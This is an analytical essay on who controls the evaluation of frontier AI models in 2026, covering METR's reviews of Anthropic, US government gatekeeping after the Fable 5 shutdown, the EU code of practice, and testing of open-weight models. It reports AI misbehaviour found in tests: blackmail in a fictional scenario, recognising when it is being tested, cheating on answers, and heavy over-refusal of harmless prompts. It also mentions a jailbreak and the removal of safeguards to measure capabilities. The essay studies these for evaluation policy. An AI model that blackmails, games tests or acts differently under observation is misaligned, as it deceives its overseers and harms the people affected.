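Evaluators inside a company also depend on what its employees will tell them. On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company had accused them of mishandling sensitive information. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had asked METR to investigate the same incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company.

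OpenAI said an investigation found a pattern of misconduct, including clear violations of its rules on handling information. It called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. It did not publish the details or link the dismissals to communication with METR.

The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI told her it dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and that its IT staff had not completed her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety above its short-term interests. Chan reported that the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material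 before sharing it.

The three sent the letter to OpenAI's safety and oversight bodies on 8 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), which drew on reporting by TechCrunch. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access.

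These statements do not establish who is right, since OpenAI has not shown its evidence and the researchers have an obvious interest in their own version. A company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, even to an evaluator it works with. The fear that OpenAI would drop METR also proved unfounded, because METR was among the four assessors OpenAI announced in November. But whichever account is true, employees who think one badly judged message to an evaluator could get them fired may say less, and the evaluator will probably never know what it missed.

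### What METR reported about Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best available test of whether an invited evaluator can be critical. Anthropic argues in published reports that its models pose a low risk of catastrophe, and it gives METR material the public does not see. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users or developers. METR read the unredacted report and described Anthropic's redactions in its review.

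A review in May was more critical. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's report on the risk that its models could automate AI research and so cause a catastrophe, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then updated its review and said it expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly. According to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR considered evidence including five passages missing from the public text, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold evidence from the public.

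In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of its safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also read examples that the public could not, and they made it think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

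This last finding supports both sides of the dispute. METR learned something unfavourable to Anthropic that no outsider without its access could have found, and Anthropic let it publish the conclusion. Without METR, readers would have had only the public evidence, which was more favourable to the company. But they had to take METR's conclusion on trust because they could not see the examples.

The same problem was more serious in November, when METR published its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. It adds that METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's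 models. Even then, METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On a combined index of test scores, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, but considered this very uncertain.

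Readers cannot see much of the evidence behind METR's figure of about two. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

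Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how one company sped up its research would interest its rivals and could make the race between the companies more dangerous. But the study was about what speeds up AI research, so a rule against helping rivals speed up was bound to remove much of the evidence. Even a narrow redaction rule can have broad effects if it protects the subject the evaluator is studying.

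The redactions matter more because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts need to see that evidence to check METR's judgement. Cotra (2026) argues for openness more generally in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. There are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control, and Cotra argues that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement.

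METR also disagreed with Anthropic about how to describe the speed-up. In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but said it might plausibly have passed two overall. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with that indicator, but "roughly two" would have given readers a better idea of the result.

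The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for progress accelerated by AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on progress it expected, not on a speed-up it had already observed. The timing does not show that METR changed Anthropic's mind, since the company had its own data and may have been reconsidering anyway.

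### Researchers nobody invited

Most researchers are never invited to evaluate a model. They can open an ordinary account, but a company's terms of service may forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, which testing those safeguards requires. The company may close a researcher's account because the prompts can be identical to an attacker's. In *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024), Marcus and Southen report that the image-generation company Midjourney banned Southen after he showed that its model could reproduce scenes from films.

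*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies make two promises to people who test their models in good faith. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who followed accepted rules for disclosing faults. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Companies could let independent bodies such as universities decide which researchers qualify, and could let researchers appeal against bans. Longpre and colleagues did not consider companies' own researcher programmes an adequate substitute, partly because the companies choose who takes part.

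The main difficulty is that an attacker can claim to be a researcher. University vetting would help, but it would exclude capable people without an institution unless the appeals process accommodated them. A company's legal promise not to sue good-faith researchers seems easier to defend, since the company can still block dangerous requests.

A safe harbour would give uninvited researchers more freedom to criticise, but not deeper or earlier access. Fable blocked document reviews by a person at Forethought, and a promise not to close accounts would not have helped them. People who test open weights on their own machines do not need the promise for those tests.

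### How much the critical reports prove

METR's reports are strong evidence against one version of the argument, that evaluators who want to be invited back will flatter their hosts. METR criticised Anthropic in May, and by October Anthropic had given it more access. METR went on to question the company's evidence, its monitoring and its description of its own progress.

It is less clear how far this result applies to other evaluators. METR does not charge Anthropic for its assessments, and its reputation depends on being seen as independent. Accenture has a large commercial relationship to protect. A small organisation that needs access to one company's models to survive might also be more cautious than METR. There is also a selection effect, because the public can read criticisms from evaluators whom companies admitted but has no comparable record from those they turned away.

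The reports address the complaint about publication even less. Anthropic decided what evidence readers could see, and in November it withheld most of what METR considered most informative. METR's right to disclose this is a substantial improvement on silent redaction. Readers know that evidence is missing and whether that affects the conclusions, unlike the hospital in the made-up case, which did not know that the company had cut a finding. But they still cannot check the parts of METR's reasoning that rely on the withheld evidence.

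METR's reviews have also not yet tested the arrangement much. In those it published in October and November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk at the time was low, and mostly disputed the reasons and the strength of the evidence. A company can tolerate that kind of criticism more easily than a report saying that its next model is too dangerous to release. Anthropic has no veto over METR's reports, so METR could publish such a conclusion, but Anthropic could still release the model and decline to renew METR's access.

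## Governments as gatekeepers

Companies find it harder to dismiss a government than an invited evaluator such as METR, because a government can pass laws that require them to hand over a model or keep it off the market. But officials who decide who may test or use a model also hold evaluation power, and they may be no more open about how they use it than a company would be. The United States tried this kind of gatekeeping in 2026, mostly without new laws.

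### From a voluntary order to a forced withdrawal

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organisations. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on advanced AI in May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand. Phone calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders reportedly led to the cancellation, according to Lawfare, a law and national security site. One concern was that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement.

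Trump signed a revised version of the order on 2 June, which cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) tells officials to develop classified tests of how well models can attack and defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order gives independent evaluators no role, and states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

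A week later Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5, the public version, had filters that blocked requests about cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 lacked some of these filters, and Insurance Journal reported that about 200 organisations could use it.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

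*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives two conflicting explanations. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that a jailbreak could turn Fable into a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that found a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

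Anthropic also said that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and others had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before launch, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. If so, one company's demonstration affected the outcome more than that testing did. Outsiders cannot tell whether the demonstration deserved that influence, because the government published neither the order nor the evidence, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out.

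The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 went only to approved US organisations. Because the two sides negotiated in private, the next company to face such an order has little guidance on how to get it lifted.

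OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone. On 26 June, at the government's request, it instead gave the model only to a small group of partners, and it told officials who they were. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

### The unpublished framework

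On 4 August officials went through the finished framework for voluntary testing with a group of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but would not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed about the meetings, reported that the framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define either term. It excluded open models. During the 30-day review, the developer would have to limit its own employees' access to the model and log who used it.

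Officials reportedly also encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. That makes the review poor at catching dangers that arise earlier in development, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued in September. The group complains that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

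Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of what it withheld, which came to 60 pages.

| Withheld records | Length | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 pages | National security and internal deliberation |
| A draft executive order from May, which the government cites as the record of its legal authority | 7 pages | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
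| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 pages | National security and confidential customer lists |

The last row gives some idea of how the selection works. Companies submit lists of customers, and officials tell the companies which customers they have cleared. An outside evaluator who wanted early access by this route would apparently still need the developer to propose it and would also need the government to approve it.

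The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. If it published its tests, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers could learn which weaknesses worried officials most. There is less reason to hide who conducts a review, how long it may last and how a company can contest the result. If the seven pages mix these rules with sensitive details, the government could publish a version with those details removed. It maintains that no part of the records can be released separately, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on that position.

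The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, had been publishing reports on the models it examined. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says officials told CAISI to pause these reports while agencies carry out the order. The government thus gained a larger role in deciding who gets a model and when, while telling the public less about what its own testers found.

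### Whether this is licensing

Under a licensing system, a company needs permission to release a product. The June order creates no such requirement, and officials call the framework voluntary. In *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October 2026), Conner nevertheless calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system, with rules so obscure that outsiders do not know which models it covers or whether companies may still share models with foreign governments.

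In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Conner argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. The government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, asked OpenAI two weeks later to limit a third, and then approved that model's wider release. In Conner's view, the request carried an implied threat because OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic. Groups with different politics reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes an involuntary preapproval regime, and the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objects that a secret framework is contrary to the rule of law.

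The label is open to doubt even if these facts are accepted. Nobody has shown that officials threatened OpenAI, and a company may have its own reasons to cooperate with a government worried about cyberattacks. A true licensing system would also need a legal basis. As Just Security notes, the administration could not lawfully require preclearance without authority from Congress, and courts would quickly block an attempt.

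Relying on courts is difficult because the pressure worked without them. Anthropic obeyed within hours, and the controls lasted 18 days. Their legal basis was uncertain. Rozenshtein thinks the department probably relied on its power to impose an export licence requirement immediately by sending a company a letter, which it had done before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Export law fits model weights fairly well, because they can be sent abroad, but it fits a hosted model less well, because the weights stay where they are. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

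"De facto licensing" therefore seems a fair description of June and early July. Whether it fits the months since is less certain, because outsiders do not know whether a company has declined a review or what happened if it did. In one respect the arrangement is worse for developers than a formal licence, which normally comes with published criteria and a right of appeal. This may be why several critics want Congress to create a stronger power. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases, through a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

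### What CAISI and AISI can demand

The two best-known government testing bodies, CAISI and AISI, have no comparable power of their own. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and is not a regulator. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to give CAISI access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every leading developer. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. These widened the coverage but did not make it compulsory.

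CAISI cannot forbid a release either. The Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of, used export controls to stop Fable, and under the June order the NSA decides which models are covered. CAISI's parent body is only one of several that the officials in charge must consult.

The British government set up AISI in 2023 without an act of Parliament, so the institute has had to ask companies for access to their models, which they have often granted. But the most capable closed models are American, so AISI's access depends on the US government as well as the developer. Anthropic let AISI test Fable's safeguards before launch, but the June directive then barred every foreign national from the model. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out allied safety institutes weakens the evidence and cooperation needed in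 a shared crisis.

### The EU's code of practice

The European Union has taken a different approach, with published rules and a regulator that can demand access. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These providers must evaluate their models and reduce the risks, but they do not need the European Commission's permission to release a model. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a provider to restrict or recall a model, and it can fine providers that refuse.

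The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out how a provider can meet these duties. The code binds only providers that sign it, but the Act applies to every provider that puts such a model on the EU market, so those that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, and no large Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

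Signatories promise to have both their own staff and qualified independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. They can go without external evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and could not find anyone suitable. The code gives a public call open for 20 working days as an example of an adequate search. A signatory that finds no suitable evaluator must take the added uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

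After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market, its chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories thereby promise safeguard-free access, which in the United States depended on each developer making an exception. They must publish their criteria for selecting these evaluators. They may not retaliate against evaluators for their findings if the evaluators follow certain rules, and they may not delay publication for more than 30 working days except in unusual cases, such as when publishing the findings would increase the risk.

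These terms address several complaints about private access agreements, but the developer still picks the evaluators. The university clinic in the made-up case could at least read the criteria and apply. Its application might not succeed, because the code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A chatbot that discourages distressed people from seeking help does not fit easily under any of them. The word "adequate" also leaves plenty of room for argument about how many evaluators a company must admit.

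The EU regulates open-weight models less strictly in some respects. A developer who publishes a model under a free licence is exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk. Under the code, publishing the weights is one permitted way to give evaluators access after release, but it may not give them the version with the fewest safeguards unless the developer publishes that one too. Signatories must protect weights from theft only until they publish them. The Commission could still order a recall, but this would not remove existing copies.

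| Question | CAISI | AISI | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it demand a model for testing? | No, it relies on agreements | No, it relies on agreements | Yes, under the AI Act |
| Can it stop or reverse a release? | No, though the department above it used export controls | No | It can require restriction or recall |
| Who chooses independent evaluators? | The developer | The developer | The developer under the code; the Commission for its own evaluations |

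### Whether the state should hold the gate

The first argument for making governments the gatekeepers is that voters can remove a government but not a company's board. It depends on voters being able to see what officials do. If a government keeps both its rules and its findings secret, voters have little to judge it by.

Governments also know things that companies do not. The NSA can compare a model's abilities with what foreign agencies can already do, and may know which flaws attackers are using. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* welcomes the June order's classified benchmark because a workable mandatory system would need a way to measure when a model has become dangerous. But secret knowledge helps only if officials have the skill to apply it. According to PYMNTS, Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology,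 told Politico that the government had not hired the experts it needed and was running an "almost vibes-based system". Khan served in an administration of the other party, but the government has published nothing to rebut him.

A government does not sell AI models, so it should be more willing than a developer to publish bad news or delay a launch. But it does use them. Three days after the June order, Trump signed a memorandum directing officials to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. An agency that wants a model's hacking capabilities for itself has reason to keep them from others, but less reason to ask whether its own use is safe.

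In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases. A gate controls who gets a model from its developer, but not how the developer, or a government that already has access, uses it in the meantime. The EU's rules go a little further by requiring providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the Commission. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, much depends on how the law defines such an incident.

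The most serious objection is that governments could abuse gatekeeping for political ends. Conner imagines an administration that gives one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuses the other's. No such case is known. There is more evidence of hostility to one company, Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated it a "supply chain risk" in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June directive. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models.

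Yet two weeks later it also restricted OpenAI's release, so hostility to Anthropic cannot be the whole explanation. Hostility might explain why Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request, but by Sacks's account, Anthropic received an order because it had already refused a request. Published standards would make favouritism easier to recognise, though they would not prevent it.

It is less clear that the framework favours established AI companies. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that firms that officials did not brief may not opt in because they know too little about it. But the framework covers only the most advanced closed models, so the delay falls mainly on the largest developers. Their customers may benefit more. A bank or security firm with trusted-partner status can use a new model to repair its software before its competitors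 have seen the model, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes companies that are eager to get that status but do not know how.

The framework also does not cover open-weight models, which limits its effect. One day after the directive against Fable, the Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at the time, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings leave the US government only a narrow path to regulating such models. Even with clear legal authority, officials could not control who tests a foreign model that anyone can download.

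## Whether open weights spread evaluation power

After Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, nobody needed permission from the company or any government to test the model. By 25 June two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, had tested how well it could find and investigate software flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Once weights are public, the developer no longer chooses the testers, limits their time, sets their questions or edits their reports. People who favour open release therefore argue that it spreads evaluation power. The evidence from 2026 supports much of this claim, but most of the prominent tests still came from organisations that already had money and expertise.

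### What testers can do with the weights

Anyone who has the weights has white-box access, so they can record the values inside the network while it processes a prompt, and change those values to see how the reply changes. Researchers use these methods to look for signs that a model is lying or has noticed that it is being tested. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, some of the institute's safety research requires access to weights.

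Weights also let testers look for abilities that a model has but does not show. A model's refusal to explain how to make a poison does not reveal whether it could. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, provides software for measuring the gap between what a model does with its safeguards and what it can do without them. A tester scores the model as released, removes its safeguards, and scores it again. The researchers tested two families of open models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. The gap in dangerous abilities grew with the size of the model, so a test of the released version alone would be most misleading for the largest ones. A provider that offers fine-tuning on a hosted model can refuse this kind of test, because it decides what training data to accept.

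Published weights let a second group repeat a test on exactly the same model. The provider of a hosted service may replace the model between tests, so two groups can get different results without realising that they tested different models. Testers who run their own copy also keep their questions from the developer, who might otherwise train a later model to answer them.

Public weights also let testers study a model separately from its filters. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, compared two copies of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot ran one copy on its own service with a filter, and another hosting company ran the second from the published weights without the filter. In a test for excessive refusals, the copy on Moonshot's service turned down 70% of harmless prompts, while the unfiltered copy turned down 4%. Moonshot's service returned nothing for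 most of the harmless prompts, which suggests that the filter stopped them. A tester limited to that service might have concluded that the model itself was extremely cautious.

Agarwal's other comparisons are harder to interpret. In a fictional scenario that gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, it did so in 4% of trials on Moonshot's service and in 22% to 26% on the unfiltered copy. But the model reasoned step by step before answering on Moonshot's service and not on the unfiltered copy, so either difference could explain the gap.

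### What outsiders found

For *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, without using Z.AI's service. It checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.AI's published scores. It tested the model on nine sets of problems in programming, mathematics, science and cyberattacks, and tested its safeguards separately.

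Z.AI had published no results on cyberattacks or safeguards, so the public depended on outsiders for both. One of CAISI's cyber tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack on each. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model Anthropic announced in April.

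CAISI also contradicted Z.AI's claim that GLM-5.2's programming ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. The secrecy of the test probably mattered more here than access to the weights, because Z.AI is unlikely to have trained the model on questions CAISI had not published.

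The results on safeguards depended on how the tester framed the request. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten ExploitBench tasks. The non-profit SaferAI also found no refusals when it gave the model tasks in offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. SaferAI's findings are compatible with the refusals of openly malicious requests if its tasks, like those in ExploitBench, did not state a malicious purpose.

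SaferAI also tried its cyber test on Claude Opus 4.7 but could not finish because the model refused so often. It could therefore measure the abilities of GLM-5.2, the open model, more completely than those of Opus. The immediate reason was GLM-5.2's weaker safeguards, and a hosted model with equally weak ones would have been just as easy to test. But if GLM-5.2 had refused, SaferAI could have tried to remove the refusals from its own copy, which it could not do with Opus.

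CAISI avoided this problem by testing the closed models with their filters switched off, presumably with help from the developers. A university could run the public tests on GLM-5.2 as CAISI did, but without similar help it could not reproduce the comparison with closed models. Comparing an open model with the best models may therefore still depend on gated access.

CAISI also did not make much use of the deeper access that weights provide. It did not test a copy of GLM-5.2 with the trained refusals removed, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks to estimate how far open models trail closed ones. It also did not use Z.AI's service. It made no special effort to draw out the model's full abilities, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

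Kimi K3 is a different case, because the two institutes tested it before its weights were public. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, before Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. The institutes seem to have used a hosted copy, since they mention that the model's "hosting setup" restricted them to selected tests.

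Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench but never gained full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, whereas the strongest models did so in an average of 20. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The institutes based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, so that estimate is less certain than those for other models.

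UK AISI and CAISI also scored GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4% in CAISI's earlier report. The weights had not changed, so the difference must come from chance or from how the institutes ran the test. Having the same weights makes a test easier to repeat but does not ensure the same score.

| Test | Copy the evaluators used | Did the test need public weights? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | Downloaded weights on CAISI's own servers | Not for most questions, but the weights freed CAISI from relying on Z.AI |
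| AISI on GLM-5.2 | A copy outside Z.AI's service | The same applies |
| SaferAI on GLM-5.2 | Not stated by The Next Web | No, since refusals also show up on a hosted copy |
| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | Apparently a hosted copy | No |
| Agarwal on Kimi K3 | Moonshot's service, and published weights run by another company | Yes, to separate the model from the filter |

Most of these tests needed only prompts and replies, so the weights mainly gave evaluators independence. An evaluator with its own copy can ask about subjects that a developer might prefer to avoid, and nobody can close its account. CAISI, for example, has tested Chinese models for political bias as well as ability. It reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

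### Available and usable

Solaiman and colleagues distinguish between making part of an AI system available and making it accessible. A developer makes weights available by publishing them, but they are accessible only to people who can also use them. That depends on resources such as computing power, on technical skill and tools, and on whether the system is useful for the purpose in question. A fully open model can therefore still be inaccessible to many of the people it affects.

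GLM-5.2 shows how much the resources can cost. It has about 753 billion weights, according to the cloud company Lambda. Even compressed to one byte per weight, the weights alone take up about 753 gigabytes of memory. vLLM's *GLM 5.2*, a guide to running the model, recommends a machine with eight H200 chips for this version. Solaiman and colleagues put the price at about $32,000 a chip in early 2025. At that price, the chips alone would cost about $256,000.

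Renting the chips is much cheaper than buying them. GMI Cloud advertises an H200 for $2.60 an hour, so eight would cost about $3,500 a week, which many university departments could afford. Testers who only need prompts and replies can spend even less by using a company that already hosts the model. According to GMI Cloud, ten companies other than Z.AI hosted GLM-5.1, the model's predecessor. AISI estimated that one long run of its network attack with GLM-5.2 would cost $46 at Z.AI's advertised prices.

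Hosting companies can let an evaluator test a model without relying on the developer, but a host may run the model with different settings or add a filter. CAISI warns that tests through outside services may give different results from its own. The evaluator also loses most of the deeper access that comes with having the weights, because the host has them and returns only the model's replies.

Retraining the whole model costs much more than running it. Solaiman and colleagues report that full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B requires 3.25 terabytes of memory, or about eight bytes for each weight. At the same rate, GLM-5.2 would need about six terabytes, roughly the combined memory of 43 H200 chips. Testers can use cheaper methods that adjust far fewer numbers, though the resulting model sometimes performs worse. Deeper tests therefore tend to cost more, and the deepest are the ones for which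 open weights matter most.

Evaluating an open-weight model also takes skill, which is harder to obtain than rented hardware. Someone has to set up the machines, choose the settings and build the software that lets the model work as an agent, and mistakes in any of these can make a capable model look weak. When CAISI left out a prompt that Z.AI recommends for mathematics problems, GLM-5.2's scores fell by 5% to 10%. CAISI knew to look for such errors, but a less experienced group might have published the lower scores as a finding about the model.

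Evaluators of GLM-5.2 also had to work without details of its training data. NVIDIA's description of the model lists the size, collection and labelling of the data as undisclosed. Graphistry suspected that Z.AI had trained the model on the output of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 without permission, and Z.AI did not respond when Axios asked for comment. Having the weights does not make it easy to check this suspicion, nor does it show testers whether the model saw the answers to a public test during training.

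In all 100 transcripts Agarwal checked by hand, Kimi K3 stated that it was being tested, and in 42 it named the exact test. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so the results are weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. CAISI can get around this problem by writing private tests, but smaller groups often have to rely on public ones. Money for new tests would help with this more than further access to the weights.

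### Who does the testing, and when

Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, also attracted testers with ample resources. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on an evaluation by the security firm Irregular, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) presents tests done for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI. A competitor's interest in finding faults can make it a diligent tester, but it also gives readers a reason to want a second opinion, which open weights allow someone else to provide.

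There is less independent work on open models than their availability might suggest. *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the firm Superagent wrote for the cloud company Ubicloud, claims that dedicated independent safety studies of these models "barely exist". The firm has an interest in making this claim because it presents its own study as the first of its kind. The claim is also somewhat overstated, since Agarwal cites earlier independent work on Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.2. Still, permission to test has clearly not been enough to produce many thorough tests.

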